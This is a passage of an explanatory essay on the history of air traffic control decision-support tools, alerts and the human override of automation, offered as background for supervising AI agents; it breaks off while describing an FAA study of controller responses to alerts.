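# What air traffic decision-support history teaches about humans overriding AI agents

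## How air traffic control divides work between people and machines

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft from colliding, in the air and on runways and taxiways, and keeps traffic orderly. Licensed controllers follow aircraft on a radar display or from a tower window and instruct pilots by radio. Since the 1970s they have worked with computers that predict conflicts, propose solutions and sound warnings. Most airliners now also carry a device whose instructions to the pilots take precedence over a controller's. How people accepted, rejected or missed the output of these computers and devices, often with only seconds to spare, is relevant to the newer job of supervising AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps and take actions themselves.

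### Controllers, sectors and separation

Nobody could watch every aircraft over a country at once, so control authorities divide the airspace into blocks called sectors, each with its own radio frequency and controller or small team. As a flight nears the edge of a sector, its controller hands it over to the next one. Splitting sectors further helps only to a limited extent as traffic grows, because every new boundary adds handovers and coordination. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control, ruled it out as a general remedy. This limit is one reason authorities turned to automation.

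The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. It staffs 313 facilities, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025). Tower controllers handle runways and taxiways, approach controllers handle the climb and descent around airports, and controllers at 21 en route centers handle the cruise. Controllers qualify for one position at a time, where a position is a set of tasks such as ground control or arrivals. The FAA aims to fully certify controllers at en route centers in three years, and a fully certified controller who moves to another facility has to certify again there. Controllers usually work a position for no more than two hours at a time.

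Controllers maintain separation, the minimum distance required between two aircraft. The FAA's *Radar Separation*, part of its standing order to controllers, sets the horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles for en route traffic below 60,000 feet, and allows 3 nautical miles up to 23,000 feet where radar coverage and local rules meet set conditions. The vertical minimum, in the FAA's *Altitude Assignment and Verification*, is 1,000 feet up to 41,000 feet and generally 2,000 feet above that. Two aircraft need to meet only one of these minimums, so one may pass directly over the other if they have the required vertical distance between them.

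These distances sound generous until one converts them into time. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 480 knots over the ground. The gap shrinks at 960 knots, which is 16 nautical miles a minute, so the last 5 miles take

5 ÷ 16 × 60 ≈ 19 seconds.

An airliner climbing at 1,500 feet a minute needs 40 seconds to gain 1,000 feet. To keep two converging jets separated by climbing one of them, a controller needs the climb to begin about 59 seconds before they would meet, when they are still almost 16 miles apart. Before that, the controller must notice the problem, choose a remedy and give the instruction, and the pilot must read it back and start the climb. A controller who notices the problem two minutes before the jets would meet has about a minute to complete the remaining steps. If only a minute or less remains, there is almost no time to act, and the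 jets are likely to lose the required separation even if they miss each other comfortably.

Jets close on each other fastest when they meet head-on. If the same two jets converge at right angles, they close the last 5 miles between them in about 27 seconds, and if one is overtaking the other at 60 knots faster, they take five minutes. A controller's time to think therefore depends heavily on the geometry of the encounter, which is hard to judge by eye on a flat display.

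### Three kinds of machine

Planning and advisory tools work furthest ahead, from some minutes to several hours. They predict where traffic will bunch or where two routes will conflict, and some propose a sequence, route or speed. Controllers use them, as do the planners who regulate the flow of traffic into busy sectors. They are called decision-support tools because they leave the decision to the controller, who can usually reject a proposal and continue by hand.

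Warnings cover the next minute or two. A conflict alert, called Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA) in Europe, warns the controller that two aircraft are, or soon will be, too close. A Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW) warns that an aircraft is too low for the terrain or obstacles. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, says these ground-based systems give up to two minutes' warning, and it expects controllers to assess each alert immediately and take appropriate action. A basic conflict alert identifies the two aircraft but doesn't suggest how to separate them. Designers have to balance earlier warnings against more false alerts, which are alerts for dangers that would not have happened.

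Airborne collision avoidance systems (ACAS) alert pilots less than a minute before a potential collision. One such system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders, independently of the controller. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic, lists a version of TCAS and the newer ACAS Xa/Xo as the only systems that European rules currently mandate. In slides for a 2024 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the FAA put the threshold for a traffic advisory at 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. This advisory helps the crew look for the other aircraft, but they must not maneuver in response to it. The threshold for a resolution advisory, which instructs the crew to climb, descend or otherwise control vertical speed, is 15 to 35 seconds.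 The longer times apply at higher altitudes.

The two head-on jets show how these periods fit together. The table uses the longest time for each machine and places the ground-based alert two minutes before the aircraft would meet.

| Seconds before the jets would meet | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 32 | Earliest conflict alert to the controller |
| 59 | 15.7 | Last moment to begin a climb that preserves separation |
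| 48 | 12.8 | Earliest traffic advisory to the pilots |
| 35 | 9.3 | Earliest resolution advisory to the pilots |
| 19 | 5 | Loss of separation |

The pilots can receive a resolution advisory, an instruction from equipment on board, about 16 seconds before the jets lose their 5-mile separation. The controller may still be trying to solve the same problem by radio, perhaps without knowing about the advisory. Nothing in this timing prevents the controller and the equipment from giving opposite instructions.

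### Which part of the task the machine does

Tools that predict equally far ahead can take over different amounts of the work. In 1997, the National Research Council defined automation broadly, as any device or system that does all or part of a function that a person used to do. Its next volume, *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), argued that what to automate should depend on what people do badly and what they do well. Controllers are weak at watching for rare, unexpected events, projecting several flight paths in space and time, and holding much in working memory. They also tend to see what they expect to see. When they have accurate information that stays in view, they are very good at solving problems, and they were better than the machines of the time at problems that called for creativity or knowledge from a distant field.

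The same volume separated automation that gathers and processes information from automation that selects an action, and treated the execution of the action as a further matter. Two of its editors, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, then developed the scheme with the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages, each of which designers can automate to a low or a high degree:

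- **Gathering information.** A radar processor combines reports from several sensors into one position symbol for each aircraft.
- **Analysing it.** A conflict alert projects two tracks forward and tests whether they will come too close.
- **Choosing an action.** The Final Approach Spacing Tool, an American program for arrivals, recommends a landing order and a runway.
- **Carrying it out.** An automated handoff transfers a flight to the next sector without a phone call between controllers.

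TCAS completes the first three stages in a few seconds and, in its basic form, leaves the fourth to the pilots. Its resolution advisory gives the crew a solution. A conflict alert stops after the second stage, so the controller still has to find one, although both warnings can sound urgent.

The three drew on a ten-level scale for the degree of automation that Sheridan had helped to devise. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. The middle levels matter most for override. At level 4 the computer suggests one action. At level 5 it executes the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it executes the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. If the person is busy, distracted or unsure and doesn't respond, the action therefore goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

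In 1998 the National Research Council recommended basing the level of automation on uncertainty and risk. The results of an automatic handoff are easy to predict and the risk is low. An automatic instruction to an aircraft is less predictable and riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly, so the council wanted lower levels of automation for choosing such actions. A resolution advisory fits this advice badly, because it gives the crew a single instruction in a dangerous and uncertain situation. The argument for doing so is that 35 seconds leave little time to compare options.

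Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing part of it. A controller who no longer projects flight paths has to check projections instead, which is a different skill. Researchers dispute how well a scheme of stages and levels predicts such changes. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control-room work, agreed with David Kaber, a critic of these models, that such models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four stages are a good way to describe what a tool does, but much weaker evidence about what its user will do.

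### What "override" can mean

An override is a person's decision to reject, change, ignore or stop what a machine advises or does. In air traffic control, the word covers situations that have little in common.

A controller may reject advice, for example when the arrivals program recommends one landing order and the controller prefers another. Nothing happens to the aircraft until the controller speaks, so rejecting the advice means some extra work and perhaps some lost efficiency. Accepting a poor suggestion without checking it properly is riskier.

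A warning doesn't propose an action, so the controller decides whether to act at all. The controller may judge that the alert is false, or that it is a nuisance alert, which is correct by the system's rules but not useful, for instance because the controller has already turned one of the aircraft. The controller overrides a warning by doing nothing, so an observer may be unable to tell whether the controller deliberately dismissed it or failed to notice it.

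A TCAS resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. According to FAA guidance reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew's reluctance to leave the flight path a controller has cleared can reduce or cancel the protection TCAS gives, and a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation." According to the FAA manual for pilots, reprinted in Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, after an aircraft maneuvers in response to an advisory, the controller is not responsible for its standard separation until it is back on its assigned altitude and course, the controller has issued other instructions, or the crew has reported the maneuver complete.

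The rules set this precedence, but pilots can still physically fly the other way. Some cockpit automation is stricter. The National Research Council described how the Airbus A320's flight computers keep the aircraft within set limits, which the crew can override only by switching certain computers off. It contrasted the A320 with the MD-11 and Boeing 777, which have "soft" limits that the crew can push through.

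### When authority is usable

A rule that gives a person the final say achieves little if that person lacks the information, time, skill or means to change the outcome.

To override, the controller of the two head-on jets needs information, time, skill and means. The information is the jets' correct positions and altitudes, and some sign that their tracks conflict. The time is the minute or so between noticing the conflict and the last useful instruction. The skill includes knowing this sector and having practised an emergency that may never have occurred on the controller's own shift. The means are a clear radio channel and aircraft that can still climb or turn. At level 7 on Sheridan's scale, the computer acts and then informs the person, so the person has information but not the means to intervene. A degraded mode, in which some normal equipment or functions are unavailable, can remove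 several conditions at once, as when maintenance takes away both an alert and a telephone line. A controller who has all four can override but may still decide wrongly, since whether an override is wise depends on who has the more accurate picture of the danger.

A person's trust in a warning system has two parts. Compliance is acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance is not checking when it gives none. A controller who turns an aircraft as soon as the conflict alert sounds is complying, and one who stops scanning a pair of aircraft because no alert has sounded is relying. Compliance can weaken while reliance stays strong. After a run of false alerts, a controller may respond slowly to the next one but still assume there is no danger when no alert sounds. Misplaced compliance leads to an unnecessary turn or climb, which may create a new conflict. Misplaced reliance is harder to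 catch, because the controller's display may look the same whether there is no danger, the software has failed to predict it, or someone has switched the alert off.

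## Plans for automatic control and the turn to advisory tools, 1970s to 1990s

In 1973 the FAA introduced NAS Stage A, an en route computer system that showed each aircraft's radar position and identity together on a digital display. Controllers still kept flight details on paper strips. In *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, a memoir of working at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the FAA, Nelson (2024) recalls a colleague asking what controllers were going to do with the automation that engineers had given them in NAS Stage A.

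The FAA responded with AERA (Automated En Route Air Traffic Control), a program in which software would find conflicts, solve them and eventually send the instructions to the aircraft. AERA was part of a modernization plan that the FAA first published in 1981, the year President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers. *Back To The Future*, by the international controllers' federation IFATCA, describes the last phase of AERA as a way to replace "pesky and disruptive" staff. The FAA's planners gave other reasons. *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages* (Lipps and Swedish, 1983) lists better service to airlines, more traffic per controller, and improved safety.

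### Six steps toward automatic control

Lipps and Swedish expected trouble if the FAA automated everything at once. Controllers would need extensive retraining, and returning to the old system would be very hard if problems appeared in the field. The plan therefore had six packages, each able to support the traffic even if the next was never introduced. In the table, a clearance is a controller's instruction or permission to a pilot, and a data link carries it as a digital message instead of speech.

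| Package | What the software would do | What the controller would do |
|---|---|---|
| AERA 1.01 | Predict flight paths and warn of conflicts with other aircraft, terrain or restricted airspace | Find a solution, test it if time allows, and issue it |
| AERA 1.02 | Also give reminders of planned altitude changes | Deliver each clearance or change it |
| AERA 2.01 | Suggest general types of maneuver | Fill in the details |
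| AERA 2.02 | Offer several complete solutions and send the chosen one by data link | Choose one or devise another, and approve the message before it goes |
| AERA 2.03 | Offer one solution, then send the clearance after a set time | Approve the solution, then hurry, hold or cancel the clearance, or let it go |
| AERA 3 | Choose solutions and send them | Monitor, and step in when necessary |

The biggest change for the controller came at AERA 2.03, which reached level 6 on Sheridan's scale, where the software sends the clearance unless the controller stops it in time. A controller who held a clearance back also had to amend the flight plan. Otherwise the planned maneuver stayed in the software's prediction, and the aircraft would eventually seem to be off course and set off alerts.

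A controller who wanted to check the advice could ask for the reasons behind a solution, or have the software compare its fuel use and delay with those of the controller's own plan. But Lipps and Swedish expected controllers to approve the advice as presented, because the software had already examined it carefully.

By AERA 3, the controller had become "an optional member of the control loop" but was still responsible for the actions taken. Lipps and Swedish said it was critical that the controller follow what the software was doing well enough to intervene, but they did not yet know how much detail the controller would need to do so.

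### Bainbridge's objection

In the same year, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper mainly about industrial process control. Its argument explains why the missing detail in AERA 3 mattered so much. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator is left with the tasks the designers found too hard to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

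Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. It also requires a current picture of the process, which operators build by controlling it. Automation removes the routine work that maintains both, so an operator who steps in during a failure may perform like a beginner just when the process is behaving abnormally. Watching the automation is a poor substitute for that work. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

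Her argument about checking is harder to answer with better training. If a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the person cannot check those decisions properly in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

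This reasoning drew on psychology and industrial experience and included no measurements from air traffic control. Fifteen years later the National Research Council had little doubt that automation erodes manual skills, but said the size of the loss among controllers was not well known. It also suggested that controllers who let software project flight paths might get worse at projecting them but better at solving conflicts, because they would start from better information.

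### The failure of the Advanced Automation System

AERA 3 never got far enough to test Bainbridge's argument on working controllers because the project it depended on, the Advanced Automation System, failed first. That project was meant to replace the computers and workstations in towers, approach facilities and en route centers.

Dillingham (1998) traced the program's estimated cost and completion date in *Air Traffic Control*, testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 1983 the FAA expected to spend $2.5 billion and finish in 1996. When IBM won the development contract in 1988, the estimates were $4.8 billion and 1998. By 1994 they had reached as much as $7.6 billion and 2003. The FAA had spent about $2.6 billion by then, and the GAO judged that $1.5 billion of it was wasted.

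The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998) blamed overambitious plans, weak oversight of the software work and the FAA's indecision about what it wanted for the program's problems. The FAA did particular damage by requiring key systems to work 99.99999 percent of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. IBM tried to meet this requirement with a very complicated design, and by 1994 the software for the new en route workstations was changing so much that each line had to be rewritten once on average. The FAA later relaxed the limit to five minutes of failure a year.

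The National Research Council cited the project as a warning against using such figures as design targets, because no analyst can list every way a system might fail. It gave the example of a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control facility with a backhoe.

In 1994 the FAA broke up the project and terminated the segment that was to include AERA. Nelson blames Congress and still thinks the decision was wrong, because MITRE's analysis showed benefits to airlines well above the cost. The same analysis found that the FAA's own running costs would not fall, which removed one of the plan's selling points. The project ended because of cost, delay and bad software management, so its end is not evidence of whether controllers could have supervised AERA 3.

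### Testing a change before issuing it

The conflict probe from the first AERA package survived. It was the only AERA function that Nelson knew to be in service by 2011, and it reached controllers through the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), which MITRE developed. Celio, Walker and McFarland (2000), in *User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Benefits During Free Flight Phase 1*, described how it worked:

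1. URET takes flight plans and radar tracks from the center's main computer. It adds winds, temperatures and each aircraft's performance, and predicts every flight's position and altitude for up to 20 minutes ahead.
2. It compares each prediction with the radar track and corrects it for the speed, climb or descent it observes.
3. It tests the predicted paths against one another and against restricted airspace. When it finds a conflict, it works out which sector to alert. Likely conflicts appear about 20 minutes ahead, and very unlikely ones closer to 10.
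4. The controller enters a possible change of route, altitude or speed as a "trial plan". URET tests whether the change solves the conflict and whether it creates another, while the real flight plan stays as it was.
5. If the controller likes the result, one action sends the amendment to the main computer.

According to Aviation Today (2002), URET's alerts went to the data controller, who assists the radar controller in the same sector. Because the radar controller usually talked to the pilots and there were 10 or 20 minutes to respond, the data controller had a realistic chance to consider a warning and reject it.

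MITRE put a prototype of URET into the Indianapolis center in 1996 and another into Memphis in 1997. At first the tool checked for conflicts only when a controller asked, but it soon checked continuously. Controllers filed reports when they thought it had gone wrong or could be easier to use, and MITRE made several major upgrades in response. By 2000 about 800 staff had trained on it, and the two centers ran it 22 hours a day.

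The safety argument for URET was based on errors that controllers had not noticed developing. Celio and colleagues cited a study of 85 losses of separation at the Atlanta center, in which 73 percent of the controllers were unaware of the developing error. They then examined errors at Indianapolis and Memphis to see what URET would have shown. In the 21 cases with reliable data, it would have given an average of seven minutes' warning. That is a long time in air traffic control, but the sample was small and drawn from past events, and a controller would still have had to look at the alert and believe it.

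Fewer than 1 percent of the reports controllers filed concerned false alerts, and about 10 percent concerned missed ones. In most of the missed cases, URET had found the conflict but alerted a different sector, or alerted later than the controller expected. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often alerts were wrong, and they leave out missed alerts that nobody noticed. GAO's *Air Traffic Control*, a 1998 review of URET's alert rates, found no clear government or industry standards for evaluating such prototypes.

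URET's predictions were also wrong if a controller turned an aircraft by radio and didn't enter the change. Celio and colleagues thought this might happen more often when controllers were busy, so warnings would come later just when they were most useful. Keeping full paper strips as well as URET increased workload, so the centers reduced strip work, but they still had to print every strip in case URET failed.

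According to MITRE, the tool's production version started at six centers between December 2001 and April 2002, and AIN's *URET Comes Online at En Route Centers* (2006) reported it working at all 20. Airlines also benefited. Aviation Today's *PARR Resolving Problems Strategically* (2003) put their savings from more direct routes and fewer altitude restrictions at roughly $18 million a year at Indianapolis and Memphis alone.

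### Putting arrivals in order

NASA's Center-TRACON Automation System (CTAS), which began in 1991, dealt with arrivals at busy airports. (A TRACON is an approach control facility.) Its Traffic Management Advisor helped coordinators plan the flow of arrivals and sent advice to en route controllers. *Design and Operational Evaluation of the Traffic Management Advisor* (Swenson, Hoang and colleagues, 1997) explains the method.

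The software first predicts the earliest time at which each aircraft could reach the runway and the meter fix, the point where an en route center hands arrivals to approach control. It then schedules them roughly first come, first served, with enough space between them. Suppose three similar jets could reach the same fix at 12:00:00, 12:00:20 and 12:00:50, each at a ground speed of 300 knots. At that speed, jets 5 miles apart are 60 seconds apart. The software schedules them for 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02, so the second must arrive 40 seconds later than it could have, and the third 70 seconds later.

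Next it checks the spacing at the runway and the number of landings the airport can accept. If the runway queue would give approach controllers more delay than they can absorb, it moves the excess back to the en route center. About 19 minutes before the fix, it freezes the schedule and shows each controller a list of the aircraft in order, with their crossing times and the delay each must lose. The controller decides how each aircraft loses that time, and can also swap aircraft in the list, which changes the plan without switching it off.

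In 1996 NASA and the FAA tried the tool during 39 arrival rushes at the Fort Worth center. In the difficult 11:30 rush, aircraft were each delayed about 70 seconds less than with the existing scheduling program. Controllers also hit their crossing times more consistently. Swenson and colleagues warned that they had too few rushes for a true statistical comparison and were reporting trends. Controllers said the tool considerably reduced the work of spacing arrivals. When the trial ended, their union, the airlines' association and the facilities all asked to keep it.

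A second CTAS tool, the passive Final Approach Spacing Tool, displayed a landing number beside each aircraft on the approach controller's radar display, along with a runway if it advised a change. The controller accepted or rejected the new runway with a keyboard entry. The tool was called "passive" because it gave no headings or speeds, which NASA planned to add in a later "active" version. Eight controllers and a supervisor worked with the engineers through several years of development and simulation, then used the tool in 25 rushes at Dallas/Fort Worth. Lee and Sanford (1998), in *The Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) Human Factors Operational Assessment*, reported an average acceptance rating of 7.82 out of 10 and little change in workload. Swenson and colleagues reported a 13 percent increase in airport throughput.

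The rating should be discounted somewhat, because nearly all the controllers who gave it had helped to shape the tool. Their complaints are more informative. They disagreed with some of the landing orders the tool suggested, and Lee and Sanford pointed out that the software accounted for traffic the controller could not see. A controller who cannot see that traffic has trouble telling a bad suggestion from a good one that takes it into account. Rejecting a good landing order probably causes some delay.

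Heinz Erzberger, the NASA engineer behind CTAS, said in Route Fifty's *NASA develops software to assist nation's air traffic controllers* (1998) that fielding the first two of these tools would cost the FAA about $600 million over eight years. But each tool did a limited job, and a controller could keep traffic moving without it.

### How far the National Research Council would go

While these trials were under way, the National Research Council's panels of 1997 and 1998 recommended different limits on automation for different parts of a decision. They favored extensive automation in gathering and combining information. Software could pick out the relevant aircraft, calculate the time until conflict from their positions and speeds, and show how certain the result was.

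The 1998 panel wanted less automation in choosing an action as uncertainty and risk rose. In the riskier cases, software should do no more than recommend a preferred option. The panel did not object to automating delivery of the clearance, because the controller would already have chosen the action and could either speak the clearance or send it with a single input. This standard permits AERA 2.02 but rules out the timer in AERA 2.03.

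One reason was that software cannot be relied on to detect its own failures. In 1997 the National Research Council argued that no designer can foresee every situation in a complex environment, so someone has to be able to step in. The 1998 panel then compared the time a controller needs to recover from a failure with the time the traffic allows.

Automation can increase the time controllers need to respond if they lose practice and awareness. It can also reduce the time they have if it is used to fit more aircraft into the airspace, because the aircraft are closer together and there are fewer safe places to send them. If lost practice adds 30 seconds to the response to the two head-on jets, that takes up half of the controller's one minute. The panel called its curves plausible but hypothetical, and asked for data on how long controllers take to respond to rare emergencies.

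It also recommended involving users and human-factors specialists in development, testing with people in realistic simulations, and introducing tools gradually while monitoring the results closely. The development of URET and CTAS had largely followed this approach.

### The case for automating separation

Advocates of fuller automation argue first that it would increase capacity. Many of the restrictions that airlines dislike, such as fixed routes and early descents, exist to keep traffic orderly enough for a person to manage. Lipps and Swedish argued that software able to find conflicts anywhere would make many of these restrictions unnecessary, and that the highest degree of automation would bring the greatest benefits. Advisory tools provide only part of these benefits because a person still has to consider every aircraft.

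They also point to human error. Controllers get distracted, misread data and misunderstand one another, and they make more mistakes when traffic is heavy and complex. Celio and colleagues noted that URET's ability to detect conflicts hardly changes with the number of aircraft. Nelson adds that AERA's planners had some success persuading controllers that they would be better off supervising the automation than handling every close call themselves.

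Erzberger took up the case again after 2000 with his Automated Airspace Concept. Software on the ground would find conflicts, work out new flight paths and send them to suitably equipped aircraft by data link, without a controller's approval. In his 2006 paper "Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control", he wrote that the software had to handle the full range of conflicts that occur in real traffic and that its solutions should resemble the ones controllers normally give. He acknowledged that no automated resolution system was yet mature enough for operational use.

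His design addresses Bainbridge's concern with a separate, simpler system that would watch for conflicts only a few minutes away and send its own avoidance maneuvers, so safety would not depend on a bored controller taking over in time. AERA 3 had included a similar automatic backup. The disagreement then becomes whether a second machine can be trusted to catch the first one's failures. Independent software would protect against a fault in the main program, but not against bad radar data or a failed data link that affects both. And if traffic has grown beyond what people can handle, controllers cannot simply take over when both systems fail.

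## Conflict and terrain warnings for controllers, and the dispute over false alarms

Conflict alert and MSAW give much less advance warning than URET does, and are meant to catch dangers the controller has overlooked. American controllers take no recorded action on many of these alerts, and researchers disagree about whether the excess alerts do harm.

### How the software triggers an alert

The FAA uses several conflict alert programs, all of them complicated. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, reduced them to one basic procedure:

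1. Designers set a minimum distance between two aircraft, and a look-ahead time long enough for a controller and a pilot to resolve most dangerous situations.
2. The software projects each aircraft's position forward from the present to the end of the look-ahead time.
3. It calculates the distance between the two aircraft at each projected moment.
4. If any of those distances is at or below the minimum, it triggers the alert.

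The programs allowed for radar noise and for turns already under way, but they could not account for a turn that was only in the flight plan. Suppose a jet flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, is about to turn 20 degrees. One minute after the turn, it will be about 2.8 miles from where a straight projection puts it. After two minutes it will be about 5.6 miles away, which is more than the en route separation minimum. A longer look-ahead therefore produces more alerts for conflicts that a planned turn would have prevented.

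With a shorter look-ahead, an alert can be correct but leave too little time to act, which Allendoerfer and colleagues call "hit but late." Some late alerts are unavoidable. If two aircraft are landing on closely spaced parallel runways and one suddenly turns toward the other, they lose separation almost at once, and no reasonable setting would give the controller enough time. In other cases, designers can allow for the response time because they know roughly how long it is. A radio exchange about a maneuver lasts 11 seconds on average, and an aircraft set up for landing needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. The controller also needs time to notice the problem and choose a remedy.

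MSAW compares an aircraft's altitude with a stored map of minimum altitudes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described the system as it then worked in a 2006 letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation*. Terminal facilities (approach control and towers) used a map of squares 2 nautical miles wide. The software issued an alert if an aircraft was within 500 feet of a square's minimum altitude, or if it predicted that the aircraft would be within 300 feet of that minimum in the next 30 seconds. Aircraft on a landing approach had separate rules because they are supposed to descend toward the ground. During an alert, "LA", for low altitude, flashed beside the aircraft on the display until the danger passed, and a tone sounded, usually for five seconds. En route centers had flashing text but no sound.

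### Why an accurate system can give mostly false alerts

Real conflicts are rare, which limits how trustworthy any single alert can be. Suppose software screens 10,000 pairs of aircraft, 10 of which are heading for a conflict. It detects 99 percent of those conflicts and gives a false alert for 1 percent of the other pairs.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
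| No conflict | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

The share of alerts that are real is

9.9 ÷ 109.8 ≈ 9 percent.

The software classifies 99 percent of the pairs correctly, but ten out of eleven alerts are false. Catching all ten conflicts would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 9.1 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to about half. Designers can cut that rate by requiring stronger evidence before an alert, but with the same data and projection method, the software will then miss more real conflicts or catch them later. To reduce false alarms and improve detection together, designers need better information, such as the planned turn.

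They can also warn about a more common event, such as a loss of separation. If 100 of the 10,000 pairs were heading for one, the same software would give 99 true alerts and 99 false ones. A system that warns of lost separation will therefore look much more accurate than one that warns only of collisions, even if the software is equally good.

On the right-hand side of the table, only about one in 99,000 pairs without an alert is a real conflict. A controller therefore has good grounds for relying on the absence of an alert, but much weaker grounds for complying with any one alert. Still, an ignored conflict can kill hundreds of people, so even a 9 percent chance of a real one justifies checking the display.

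### Two approaches to the same hill

Early on August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, was approaching Guam. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, staying above a set altitude until they passed each point on the approach. The captain descended too early, and the aircraft hit Nimitz Hill, about 3 miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board.

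The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) attributed the accident mainly to how the captain prepared for and flew the approach, and to the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. It also found that the FAA had contributed to the accident by deliberately inhibiting MSAW at Guam and managing the system poorly.

In March 1993, staff at Guam prepared a change to the minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) system to get rid of numerous nuisance alerts. It confined MSAW to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar. The ring covered less than 4 percent of the original area and excluded the airport and all the ground around it. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), the facility, the FAA's regional office and its technical center reportedly agreed to this as a temporary measure, but nobody documented the agreement. The change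 took effect in February 1995, and a new software version included it again in April 1996. FAA evaluators recorded the restriction in July 1995, but only as an informational item, because the agency had no established MSAW policy requiring a correction. Their April 1997 report didn't mention it.

Other people had overridden nearly every terrain alert two and a half years before the crash, so the controllers on duty that night had almost none to accept or reject. A second radar system at the facility could still show a visual warning, but the warning appeared about six seconds before impact.

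Nobody can say whether a working alert would have saved the flight. The NTSB calculated that the crew would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if they had begun to climb 12 seconds before impact, so even a fairly late call from a controller might have been enough. But an automatic callout sounded in the cockpit 12 seconds before impact, and the captain did not react to it properly.

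The FAA restored MSAW at Guam 17 days after the crash. Even with adjusted settings, it gave about 18 nuisance alarms a day. The agency then rechecked all 193 of its MSAW sites and flew test aircraft at 23 of them. At Florence, South Carolina, the flights revealed another inhibited area that the agency hadn't known about. MSAW testing had never been required when a new radar was put into service.

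Five years later, on December 17, 2002, a Philippine Airlines Airbus A330 also came in too low over Nimitz Hill and struck power lines at the top. This time MSAW had worked, showing a terrain alert on the approach controller's display for 75 seconds and sounding a five-second tone at the start. She heard the tone but didn't call the tower or the crew, because she wrongly believed that a second alarm would sound if the danger continued. She told NTSB investigators that MSAW alerts "go off all the time." The crew escaped because the aircraft's own ground-proximity system warned them, and they climbed away with about 30 feet to spare.

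### Alerts that controllers did not act on

The Philippine Airlines flight is one of the cases in the NTSB's 2006 letter, which drew on 11 accidents between December 2002 and February 2006. In ten, an aircraft apparently flew into terrain while under the pilot's control, and the other was a midair collision.

That collision happened on February 8, 2006, near Gillespie Field in California. A controller at the Southern California approach facility turned a small Cessna onto a course that converged with another Cessna's. About 30 seconds later the conflict alert began to flash, and it continued for about 40 seconds until the aircraft collided, killing the three people aboard. The alarm is audible in the background of the controller's radio transmission. Two controllers at that position and a third at a neighboring one said they had not seen or heard an alert.

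In May 2004, two controllers at the same facility had missed a terrain alert. They had not noticed that the wrong pilot had read back a descent instruction, and that pilot's aircraft flew into a mountain, killing both people on board. An en route controller who had just handed the flight over also received an alert, which was still active more than a minute later when he removed the aircraft's label from his display. He told investigators he'd had no reason to suspect a problem with the descent.

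The en route controller evaluated the alert and dismissed it, while the approach controllers apparently never noticed theirs. The NTSB found that the controllers in these cases seemed conscientious and attentive. When investigators asked why they might have missed warnings, the controllers repeatedly mentioned the number of nuisance alarms.

Allendoerfer and colleagues later summarized the letter as 11 cases in which controllers missed an alert or failed to act properly on one, but not every case in the letter fits that description. A flight over mountains near Santa Barbara got no alert because the pilot was navigating by sight and hadn't asked for the service. In a crash near Denver, the tower's audible alarm could not sound until the aircraft was within 5 miles of the airport. The tower controller warned the pilot immediately, a few seconds before impact. At Houston in 2004, MSAW gave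 only 11.5 seconds' warning before a business jet hit a light pole. The FAA had set MSAW to tolerate low visual approaches so as to limit nuisance alarms, and the system had no separate setting for aircraft approaching in cloud.

The letter is good evidence that attentive controllers can fail to act on a correct alert. But investigators chose these cases because something had gone wrong, and they did not count the alerts that controllers handled well. The controllers' explanation is plausible, but it came from people accounting for their own failure after an accident.

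### Counting the alerts nobody needed

Partly in response to the letter, the FAA had Allendoerfer and colleagues find out what controllers normally do when an alert appears. They collected records of 36,705 conflict alerts and 11,744 MSAWs from 5 en route centers and 17 terminal facilities. They picked mainly the sectors and hours with the most alerts, obtained the voice recordings, and listened to what controllers said about each aircraft from five minutes before the alert to five minutes after. Two of the terminal facilities supplied no usable recordings, and the final sample contained 607 conflict alerts and 178 MSAWs.

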